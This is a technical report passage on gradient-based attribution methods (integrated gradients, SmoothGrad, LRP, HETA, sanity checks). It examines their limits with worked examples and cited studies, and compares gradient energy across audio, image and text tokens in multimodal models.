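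Eight steps may be too few to calculate the scores accurately. A computer approximates the integral with a weighted sum of slopes at a few points, which can miss a short stretch where the output changes quickly. Suppose the input to the saturated function is 20 instead of 2. The slope is then nonzero only on the first 5% of the path. If we take slopes at the midpoints of eight equal steps, the first is 6.25% of the way along, so all eight slopes are zero and the score is 0 instead of 1. If we take them at the start of each step, only the first is nonzero and the score is $20 \times 1/8 = 2.5$. Using the midpoints of twenty equal steps gives the correct score.

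This problem could arise in practice with audio. If a recogniser works well on quiet speech, most of the change in its score may occur at very low volumes, near the start of a path that begins in silence.

Completeness can be used to check whether the calculation took enough steps. The scores should add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, which can be computed with one forward pass on the baseline and one on the input. If they don't, the calculation needs more steps. A close match is good evidence that the individual scores are accurate, but not proof, because their errors can cancel. Bau Lab says the method usually takes 50 to 300 forward passes. Nguyen and colleagues use only 5 to 20 steps to choose which tokens to use for steering a model. In their tests on text, which used 5 steps, removing the tokens with the most negative scores made the preferred response more likely, and removing those with the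 most positive scores made it less likely. A few steps can therefore be enough to find the tokens with the most extreme scores, even if they would not give accurate scores for every token.

### SmoothGrad

In a deep network, the gradient can change abruptly between two inputs that look or sound the same. SmoothGrad averages it over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

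The average describes the neighbourhood of the input, so it is less affected by irregularities at a single point. It also gives some credit to an input that is just below the maximum. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both inputs of the maximum, $b$ exceeds $a$ in 24% of the copies, so the average slopes are 0.76 for $a$ and 0.24 for $b$. If $b$ were 0.5, it would almost never exceed $a$, and its average slope would again be close to zero.

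Saturation remains unless the noise is large. At $x = 2$, a noisy copy has a nonzero slope only if the noise lowers $x$ by more than 1. This practically never happens when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. It happens in 16% of copies when the standard deviation is 1, but that is half the size of the input.

When we combine SmoothGrad with gradient energy, we have to average the gradients over the noisy copies of the input before squaring. If the slope at a sample is 1 in half of the copies and −1 in the rest, the average slope is 0 and so is its energy. Averaging the energies instead gives 1, which keeps the fluctuations that SmoothGrad is meant to remove.

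### Gradient-weighted attention

Attention weights do not depend on which output we want to explain. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each weight by the slope of the target score with respect to that weight. The common version keeps only positive products and averages them over the $H$ attention heads in a layer:

$$\bar A_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\!\left(0,\; A^{(h)}_{ij}\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^{(h)}_{ij}}\right).$$

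Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. Multiplying the attention matrices $A$ across layers, while accounting for residual connections, gives a score for each input token.

Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.8 and a slope of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a slope of 2. Raw attention ranks the first token higher, but multiplying each weight by its slope gives 0.08 and 0.4, which ranks the second higher. Multiplying by the slope ties the score to a specific target output, which raw attention lacks. Saturation is still a problem, because a weight with a slope of zero scores zero.

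Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that the method also discards evidence against the output, explains only the attention part of the network, and produces coarse maps that often look like checkerboards on images. With audio, it also cannot locate a sound within a signal token or undo the encoder's mixing.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the governing principle as conservation, meaning that the relevances in every layer add up to the same prediction score. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ji}$ and outputs $z_j$, the rule is

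$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. An activation function passes its relevance back unchanged, which repairs many cases of saturation. The S-shaped function $\tanh$ has a value of 0.995 at 3 but a slope of only 0.01. Gradient times input gives this input 0.03, while LRP gives it the full 0.995.

Whether LRP repairs saturation can depend on how the network computes the function, though. If a network computes $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, the inner maximum is 0 at $x = 2$, so LRP assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 and none to $x$. A single activation equal to $\min(x, 1)$ gives the same outputs, yet LRP would assign the whole score to $x$. Integrated gradients give $x$ a score of 1 either way, because they depend only on the function. LRP can also still miss redundant inputs. If a network computes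 the maximum of $a$ and $b$ as $a + \max(0, b - a)$, the second term is zero when $b \le a$, and LRP assigns everything to $a$.

Transformers contain operations for which the older rules work badly. Early versions, according to *A Close Look*, did not pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks at all. AttnLRP adds rules for three operations:

- **Products.** Attention multiplies weights by value vectors, and AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. For $S = ab$ this means 3 each, as with integrated gradients.
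- **Normalisation.** A normalisation layer divides a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost the same. The products of slope and input therefore nearly cancel, and gradient times input loses almost the whole score. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, which preserves it.
- **Softmax.** This function turns attention scores into weights. It gives equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so AttnLRP assigns part of the relevance to a constant term instead of forcing the inputs to account for everything.

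In practice, LRP can run as a single backward pass with modified slopes, similar to gradient times input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this version in forecasting models as a low-compute stand-in for gradient energy, assuming that the two rise and fall together, which is not always true. For $3a + b$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 12$, $a$ has the higher energy (9 versus 1) but the lower relevance (6 versus 12).

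### Curvature

The gradient can also be zero for an input that affects the score, if the score is at a peak. Suppose a model's score for a musical note is highest at one pitch and falls if the pitch moves either way. The slope at the peak is zero, but the curve bends sharply there. Second derivatives measure this bend, and the Hessian is the matrix that contains them all.

HETA combines curvature with two other quantities for text models. The score of input token $i$ for the output token at position $T$ is

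$$A_i = M_i\,(\beta\, C_i + \gamma\, D_i).$$

$C_i$ measures the size of the second derivatives of the output's log-probability with respect to token $i$. $D_i$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much masking the token changes the output distribution. The gate $M_i$ uses attention and value vectors to give weight only to tokens with a path to the output. Pramanik and colleagues set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

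The curvature term does not help in flat regions, although they give those regions as the reason for including it. In the saturated function at $x = 2$, the first and second derivatives are both zero. In their smooth example, $\log(1 + e^z)$, both are about 0.000045 at $z = -10$. The masking term does detect the importance of $x$ despite saturation, because masking $x$ changes the output from 1 to 0. But it masks one token at a time, so it would still miss much of the importance of redundant tokens.

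In theory, the curvature term includes all the second derivatives that involve token $i$, including mixed derivatives with other tokens, but the algorithm uses only those within the token's own embedding. For $S = ab$, all the curvature comes from the interaction between $a$ and $b$, so the algorithm's curvature term is 0 for both inputs.

HETA's own tests suggest that curvature is the least important of its three parts. In one test, the researchers swapped evidence into a text at a middle layer and checked whether any of the top five tokens came from that evidence. Across four models, at least one did in 86% of cases with full HETA, 77% without curvature, 73% without masking and 70% without the gate.

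### Accuracy and cost on text models

Achtibat and colleagues compared most of these methods on LLaMA 2-7b, a text-only language model. They removed tokens from the most to the least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the method better separated important tokens from unimportant ones. The last column gives the passes needed for one target score, where $n$ is the number of steps or noisy copies.

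| Method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Next word (Wikipedia) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | None |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | $n$ forward, $n$ backward |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | $n$ forward, $n$ backward |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1.61 | 9.79 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 1 forward, 1 backward |

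Integrated gradients did much better than gradient times input, as expected from the saturation example. But two methods that need only one backward pass did even better, so extra passes do not always produce a better map. SmoothGrad was worse than random on Wikipedia even though the researchers tuned its settings. AttnLRP can save memory by recomputing intermediate values, which adds a second forward pass.

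The ranking varies with the model. On questions whose answer appears in the text, the top-ranked token under integrated gradients was part of the answer 68% of the time in Mixtral 8x7b but only 10% in Flan-T5-XL. For AttnLRP, the figures were 96% and 94%.

LRP methods need additional tuning on image models. On a vision transformer, an older version of LRP scored 2.53 with the standard rule for linear layers and 6.06 with a variant of the rule that reduces noise. AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the same variant, so most of the gain came from noise reduction. The variant has a parameter that researchers must adjust for each model, according to Achtibat and colleagues.

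Pramanik and colleagues report a larger lead for HETA. They used Soft-NC, which perturbs tokens according to their scores and measures the shift in the output. On a test of long-range word associations, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J and 9.9 with Llama-3.1-70B, while integrated gradients scored 1.87 and 0.13. HETA has an advantage in such tests because one of its terms already measures the effect of masking, although that term alone averaged only 2.23 across several datasets with GPT-J.

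Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to accept. One metric scales the total attribution to 1, then subtracts the attribution on irrelevant text from the attribution on relevant text. The result can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports values up to 5.10. The running times for three versions of HETA on GPT-J are also the same for 1,024-token inputs as for 512-token inputs. Without an independent replication, the size of HETA's advantage is uncertain.

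One of its comparisons is directly relevant to gradient energy because it replaces the curvature term with squared gradients. This cut the time for 1,000 examples from 455 to 240 seconds, but lowered the score on a deletion test from 0.61 to 0.52 and agreement with labelled evidence from 0.89 to 0.81. Squared gradients therefore kept most of the measured quality in about half the time, though HETA's gate and masking term were still in place.

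These methods need more computation for long inputs and answers. Running eight-step integrated gradients separately for 20 answer tokens takes 160 forward and 160 backward passes. HETA needs a masked forward pass and at least one product of the Hessian with a random vector for every input token, so a 30-second recording in Voxtral would require at least 375 of each per answer token. AttnLRP needs one backward pass per answer token, the same as the plain gradient.

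The results on text may not carry over to sound, since neither SmoothGrad nor integrated gradients improved the word timings in Zeyer and colleagues' tests.

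## What gradients cannot show in principle

Some problems with gradient maps remain even with a good baseline and exact gradients. A gradient describes one score at one point, which may not be enough to answer our question. How serious each problem is for token-aligned gradient energy depends on the target score and on whether we are asking about sensitivity or dependence.

### Logits that change without changing the answer

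A language model gives each token $i$ in its vocabulary a logit $f_i(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

Adding the same amount $h$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^h$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that $h$ can be any function of the input. The probabilities then stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla h$.

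Suppose a model with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ chooses between "Danube", with logit $2x_1$, and "Rhine", with logit 0. All the gradient energy of the "Danube" logit is at $x_1$. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the slopes of the "Danube" logit become 2 and 10. $x_2$ then has 96% of the energy, even though it has no effect on the answer.

Log-probabilities avoid this problem. Since $\log p_i = f_i - \log \sum_j e^{f_j}$, the gradient is

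$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j .$$

Adding $h$ to every logit adds $\nabla h$ to the first term and $\sum_j p_j \nabla h$ to the second. The probabilities sum to 1, so both additions equal $\nabla h$ and cancel. In a logit difference $f_i - f_k$, $h$ cancels directly.

The argument therefore applies to gradient energy only when the target is a single logit. It also applies to integrated gradients of a single logit, such as those Jiang and colleagues computed for the logit of the predicted rating. Removing part of the input has the same problem if we record the change in a logit, because that change includes the change in $h$. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

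The argument shows that such models can exist, but not that training produces them. The usual training loss doesn't rule them out, because it depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023) note in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two training runs could therefore produce models that behave identically around an input but have very different logit gradients.

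Logit maps often look sensible. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods located relevant image regions better with logits than with probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation. We can read a class's logit as a measure of how typical the picture is of that class. Its gradient then shows which changes would make the picture more typical. Such a map can follow the object closely without showing how the model tells one class from another.

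They tested this idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, by training some networks so that their logits were better measures of typicality. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the average pixel value and measured an ordinary network's accuracy. Gradients from the specially trained networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels that the ordinary network didn't need. A good result on a removal test may therefore reflect the pictures more than the model.

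### Confident answers

Because the probabilities sum to 1, we can rewrite the gradient of the log-probability as

$$\nabla \log p_i = \sum_{k \ne i} p_k \left(\nabla f_i - \nabla f_k\right).$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives a matching formula for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps. The log-probability gradient already contrasts the chosen token with every alternative, weighting each alternative by its probability.

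These weights add up to $1 - p_i$, so gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident. With two options and $p_i = 0.999$, the gradient is 0.001 times the gradient of the logit difference and has a millionth of its energy. The shares don't show this reduction.

Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can easily dominate gradients this small. Rounding is one possible source of that noise. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 0.999 rounds to 1. The two terms that contain $\nabla f_i$ then cancel, leaving only $-0.001\,\nabla f_k$. In the altered river model, all the energy would go to the irrelevant input $x_2$. Computing the softmax in 32-bit precision prevents this.

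Whole answers have a different problem: uncertain tokens dominate the gradient of the summed log-probabilities. Suppose a model begins its answer with "The" at a probability of 0.6 and continues with "Danube" at 0.999. If the model chooses between two options at each step, the gradient of each token's log-probability is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by one minus the token's probability. The weights are therefore 0.4 for "The" and 0.001 for "Danube". If the logit differences have equally large gradients, the ratio of gradient energy, which is the squared gradient, is 160,000 to 1. The map for "The Danube" would almost entirely reflect the choice of "The" as the first word.

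The gradient map for a predicted token also depends on which other tokens are likely. If the model gives "Danube" a probability of 99.9% and most of the remaining 0.1% goes to "danube", the map mainly shows which inputs favour the capital letter. Taking the gradient of the logit difference between "Danube" and a chosen alternative, such as "Rhine", avoids this, and that gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident.

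Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities to logits, but suggest that methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with logits. They also tried log-probabilities and found that the maps rarely looked different from those for probabilities. We would expect this, since the two gradients differ only by the factor $p_i$.

Tiny, rapid fluctuations in the score can distort the gradient even when the score is a log-probability. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the log-probability changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. Gradient energy would then be high, although the score is that sensitive only to extremely small changes in the input. SmoothGrad removes most of this effect.

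### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can reveal how a model would respond if one input changed within a certain range. For example, would raising the input raise or lower the score? Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete (its scores add up to the score difference from the baseline).
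- It is linear in their sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever a model does near the input, the class contains models that do the same there and follow various piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
- The baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.

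Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet the first two conditions. When all four hold, no rule that uses only the attribution can reliably beat random guessing at telling two kinds of behaviour apart. More precisely, any such rule's lowest rate of correct detections, over all the models in the class, is no higher than its highest rate of false alarms.

Four models, each with one input, show why. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0. Because there is only one input, any complete method must attribute to it the whole difference between the model's scores at 2 and at 0.

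| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Complete attribution | Slope at 2 | Gradient energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $\max(0, x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: $2x$ up to $x=1$, then $3-x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C: $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: $x-1$ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Raising $x$ slightly from 2 raises the score in A, lowers it in B and leaves it unchanged in C, yet all three have the same complete attribution. A and D behave identically around 2 but have different attributions, because they differ at the baseline.

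The theorem does not cover plain gradient energy, which is not complete because the energies do not add up to a difference in scores. Dividing them by their total only makes them add up to 1. In the table, gradient energy distinguishes C from A and B, which the complete attribution cannot do. But squaring removes the sign, so gradient energy cannot distinguish A from B. It also cannot distinguish A from D, although setting the input to zero lowers the score by 1 in A and by 2 in D.

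When removing an input means setting it to the baseline, the theorem also doesn't address what this report calls dependence, because it covers only changes that stay away from the baseline. With only one input, a complete attribution equals the effect of removing that input. The theorem is no reason to prefer the gradient for finding out what removing a word would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues do prove that the plain gradient can always be used to determine whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. As they state it, the result requires one size of change to work for every model, which is too strong. For example, the function $1000x^2$ has a slope of zero at $x = 0$, but moving to 0.01 changes its value by 0.1, and for any smaller step, a large enough multiplier would produce the same change. The result holds if we limit how sharply the models can curve.

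Complete and linear methods can fail on average, even if we don't require guarantees for every possible model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for certain baselines.

The experiments were less favourable to gradients than the theory. Each test changed one input by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect's direction and whether it was large. On tabular data, plain gradients sometimes did much better than guessing. On three datasets of small images, every method, including plain gradients, performed close to chance. These image tests scored single pixels, but a token's gradient energy combines hundreds of them, so maps pooled by token could do better.

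Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. This works without special assumptions about the attribution method, but it can take many evaluations. For a model with bounded slopes, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

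### Places where the evidence could have been

A gradient can also highlight a part of the input that contains no evidence. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) demonstrated this with BlockMNIST, a set of images each made of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the correct label. The other contains a square pattern that is the same for both labels.

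The networks classified 99.99% of these images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction, so the predictions depended on the digit. But the gradients were large in both the digit block and the pattern block.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to what they call *feature leakage*, in which the gradient highlights places where evidence appears in other images as well as where it appears in this one. To test the explanation, they built a second dataset with the digit always at the top. Networks trained on it had large gradients only in the digit's block.

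They also prove a result for a simplified version of the task, in which the input consists of $d$ blocks and the signal appears in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random. A very wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes with the largest possible margin and still have equal gradient norms in all of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero gradient in the rest. With ten blocks, the block that contains the signal has 20% of the gradient energy, the same as each of four blocks that contain nothing useful. A real network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

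This argument applies to token-aligned gradient energy because each block acts as a token. A better target score does not help, because the theorem concerns the gradient of the loss, which for the correct label is the negative of the log-probability gradient. The gradient correctly reflects sensitivity, since the network has to respond to evidence wherever it may appear, and changing an empty block can therefore change the score. But it is a poor guide to what the score depends on, because removing the empty block's contents changes nothing.

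The same applies to audio models, since a word can occur at any point in a recording. Leakage may be one reason Zeyer and colleagues found active gradients in silence, although they still got useful timings.

Shah and colleagues also tested ordinary images. They trained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then compared the two networks' accuracy. For standard ResNets, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the *smallest* gradients were more useful when they kept less than 40% of the image. For a simpler network on house numbers, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful, as expected. On pictures of clothing, that network's gradients did no better than random scores.

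Training a network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input can reduce the problem. After such training, the gradients largely ignored the empty block in BlockMNIST, and on all four sets of ordinary images, the pixels with large gradients became more useful than those with small gradients. A gradient map may therefore be more trustworthy for a model trained this way, but the main experiments used simple networks and ResNets, not multimodal transformers.

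### Shifting the input

Some attributions depend on arbitrary choices about how to write down the signal. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, considered two networks, one of which receives every input with a constant $m$ added. If the first layer of the original network computes $w^\top x + b$, the second network can compensate with the bias $b - w^\top m$:

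$$w^\top(x+m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b .$$

All later layers then receive the same values, so the two networks have the same outputs and gradients. But gradient times input changes from $g_i x_i$ to $g_i(x_i + m_i)$. Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits by shifting the pixel range from $[0, 1]$ to $[-1, 0]$. The shift changed the maps for gradient times input but not the plain gradient maps.

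Integrated gradients also changed when the baseline was an array of zeros, because zero is black in the first range and white in the second. They stayed the same when the baseline was a black image in both ranges. In general, the baseline has to shift along with the data for the attributions to stay the same.

In audio, for example, a spectrogram in decibels needs a reference level, and changing that level adds a constant to every cell. A network can compensate by adjusting its biases, so the choice of level need not affect the answer. It does change gradient times input, but not gradient energy.

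Each frequency band's share of the gradient energy can change when the bands are scaled separately, though not when the whole input is scaled by a single factor. If we double the values in one band and halve the weights applied to them, the model's answers stay the same, but the gradients in that band are halved and their energy falls to a quarter. We therefore need to know how the model's preprocessing normalises the signal before comparing maps.

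*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that attribution maps for image classifiers can be altered without changing the predictions. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) shows the same for audio classifiers.

### Randomising the model

A map that explains a trained model should change if we destroy what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

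Plain gradients passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of a network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps. The rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost immediately when they compared signed scores, but stayed high when they compared absolute values. Multiplying by the input preserves its shape in the map, even if the gradients are meaningless.

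Gradient energy is unsigned, so only the comparison of absolute values applies to it. The loudness correction by Zeyer and colleagues could have the same effect as multiplying by the input.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. The map of a random network may highlight it, and so may a correct map of a trained network. The similarity of the two maps therefore does not show that the method ignores the model.

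Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one, each picture combined two smaller ones, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation check is reasonable but may be too weak to distinguish between methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

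A second objection is that similarity scores can stay deceptively high even when the upper layers are random, because some structure from the input survives. Binder and colleagues showed this in 2023, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) therefore leaves out one common measure, which compares the local structure of two images.

Recent tests on vision transformers support this concern. For the transformer variant in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomising the classification layer reduced the rank correlation between maps more sharply than the ordinary correlation. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a transformer for medical images, integrated gradients changed the most of the methods tested, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 after full randomisation. The model's built-in explanation map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but its patch rank correlation became negative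 and only 10.9% of the top tenth of patches overlapped, compared with 10% by chance.

Gradient energy can produce equally misleading similarities because it is never negative. Suppose four tokens have shares of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% before randomisation and 24%, 25%, 25% and 26% afterwards. The cosine similarity is 0.998, although the order has reversed. Rank correlation and the overlap between the top tokens are safer measures.

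For a multimodal model, it would make sense to randomise the weights of the language model and the encoder separately. If the attribution map barely changes when only the language model is randomised, it mainly reflects the encoder or the input signal and cannot explain why the language model produced its answer. If the map does change, it depends on what the language model has learned, but it may still highlight the wrong part of the recording.

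## Comparing image, audio and text tokens on one scale

The tokens of a recording are easier to rank against one another than against the words of a question. Within a recording, all the gradients have the same units, so changing the units multiplies every token's energy by the same factor and leaves each token's share of the total unchanged. Audio, images and text have no common unit, and they also differ in the number of tokens they produce and the size of the token vectors.

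### What a change of units does

Suppose a model takes audio samples $x$ between −1 and 1. A second version takes the same samples as 16-bit integers $u$ and divides them by 32,768 before doing anything else. The two versions always give the same answers. With $x = cu$ and $c = 1/32{,}768$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial u_i} = c\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial u_i}\right)^2 = c^2 \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 .$$

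Storing the audio as integers multiplies its gradient energy by $c^2$, which is about a billionth. If the recording had an energy of 6 and an accompanying photograph had 4, the recording's share of the total would fall from 60% to almost nothing.

Gradient energy measures sensitivity to faint noise, so comparing modalities means deciding how much hiss in a recording is equivalent to a given amount of grain in a photograph. We could set the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ to 1% of the typical variation in each modality. The choice of units would then not matter, because a change of units that shrinks the energy would increase $\sigma^2$ by the same factor. But using 1% for both would still be arbitrary, and text has no obvious equivalent of faint noise.

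Gradient times input doesn't depend on the scale, because the two factors of $c$ cancel:

$$u_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial u_i} = \frac{x_i}{c}\cdot c\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the score independent of the input's units, but the score is still sensitive to shifts of the input, as Kindermans and colleagues found. Integrated gradients avoid both problems if the baseline is rescaled and shifted along with the input, but they need a baseline for each modality. Replacing a recording with silence may remove much more or much less information than replacing text with padding.

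### Token counts and vector sizes

LLaVA-1.5 turns a picture into 576 tokens, while a question may have about 50. If the picture and the question each had half of the total attribution, the average text token would score more than eleven times as high as the average image token. Ranking all the tokens together would then put most of the text tokens first, even though the two inputs mattered equally.

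Comparing totals avoids this problem for gradient energy, but not for norms. If we cut a patch with the same gradient at every pixel into four equal parts, each part has a quarter of the energy, so the total stays the same. But each part has half the original norm, so the sum of the norms doubles. A model with smaller patches would therefore seem to rely more on the image.

The length of the token vectors also affects the comparison if we take gradients with respect to those vectors instead of the signal. Language models usually normalise a vector before each layer processes it, so a vector 100 times as long can have the same influence on the answer. But a change of a given size then has only a hundredth of the effect, so the longer vector gets a hundredth of the gradient and a ten-thousandth of the energy. In real models, this relation is only approximate because residual connections also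 carry the unnormalised vector forward.

*LatentLens* (2026) reports that image tokens have larger norms than text tokens in every model it examined, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Image vectors also differed in scale by a factor of about 100 between models built on OLMo-7B and those built on LLaMA3-8B or Qwen2-7B, so comparing gradients between models is unsafe even for image tokens alone. Some projections reduce the gap between image and text norms considerably, but *The Unseen Bias* (2025) still found a substantial gap in every model it analysed.

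Taking gradients just after the first normalisation may make different types of token easier to compare. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports that in LLaMA-Omni, a speech model, the normalised speech vectors were between 0.64 and 1.08 times as long as the normalised text vectors.

A mismatch in scale can also cause a model to neglect one of its inputs. During early training of the speech synthesiser in *GEPARD* (2026), audio vectors had norms of about 32 and text vectors about 0.5 to 0.7. Text tokens received about a fiftieth as much attention as audio tokens, and the model learned to generate audio without using the text. We therefore can't conclude from a difference in norms alone that a low gradient is misleading, because the model may in fact be neglecting that input.

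### Low gradients on images

Early evidence that models neglect images came from Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Magic, MERLIM*, a benchmark for vision-language models. For each token in an answer, they backpropagated from the highest logit and calculated what proportion of the gradient fell on the image, the question and the answer so far. They averaged these proportions over all answers. The table also shows the results for only the top ten tokens of each kind.

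| Model and tokens counted | Image | Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, all | 27.7% | 44.8% | 28.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, top ten | 11.5% | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| InstructBLIP, all | 24.9% | 47.5% | 29.0% |
| InstructBLIP, top ten | 20.0% | 52.0% | 29.4% |

The rows in the paper add up to slightly more than 100%, and the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers summed norms, squares or absolute values.

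In InstructBLIP, ten of the 32 image tokens had about 73% of the image's gradient, compared with the 31% they would have had if it were evenly spread. These tokens do not correspond to regions of the picture. They come from the Q-Former, a module between the image encoder and the language model, whose 32 learned query vectors can each collect information from the whole image. The 73% therefore shows that a few queries dominate. To find out which regions those queries draw on, we would have to trace the gradient back to the pixels.

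In LLaVA-1.5, the average question token had about 18 times as much gradient as the average image token. Villa and colleagues conclude that the models prioritise language over images, but the scale of the vectors could also explain the difference. If the image vectors were ten times as long as the text vectors, normalisation alone could account for most of it. The question also specifies the task, so an answer can be sensitive to the question's wording and still depend on the picture.

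Their experiments with edited images provide better evidence of neglect. They used a program to remove one object at a time and fill the gap to match the background. In one example, InstructBLIP listed a tennis racquet in a photograph and still listed it after they removed it. Across the five models with the best precision, removing the only object of a category lowered precision by an average of 8%, because the models kept naming objects that were no longer there.

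However, the models did use the images for some tasks. On one set of yes-or-no questions about objects, the language model FlanT5-XL answered 42% correctly without the picture, and the version of InstructBLIP built on it answered 81% correctly with the picture. Part of the gap comes from counting "do not know" answers as errors. When FlanT5-XL answered yes or no, it was right 69% of the time.

The version built on Vicuna-7B scored 91% on the same questions but only 20% when they were negated, so it must have given the same answer to both forms of at least 71% of the questions. Its answers therefore seem not to depend on the picture, although "no" can be a natural reply to both "Does the clock have wheels?" and "Does the clock not have wheels?"

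*When Language Overrules* (2025) describes overreliance on text as a recurring finding for images, video, audio and other inputs, and measures it using attention. Attention is also a flawed measure, but the edited images suggest that some of the apparent neglect of non-text inputs is real. Gradient shares do not reliably measure the extent of that neglect.

Text does not always dominate attribution either. Nguyen and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank image and text tokens together, and found that image tokens made up at least a fifth of the top tokens in 69% of examples.

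### Evidence that passes through the answer

Gradient attribution can also understate the image's influence when a model reasons before answering. Suppose a model sees a speed limit sign, writes "The sign reads 40", and then gives "40" as its final answer. The text already written nearly determines the final token, as "The Dan" does for "ube", so that token's gradient at the image may be close to zero even though the number came from the image.

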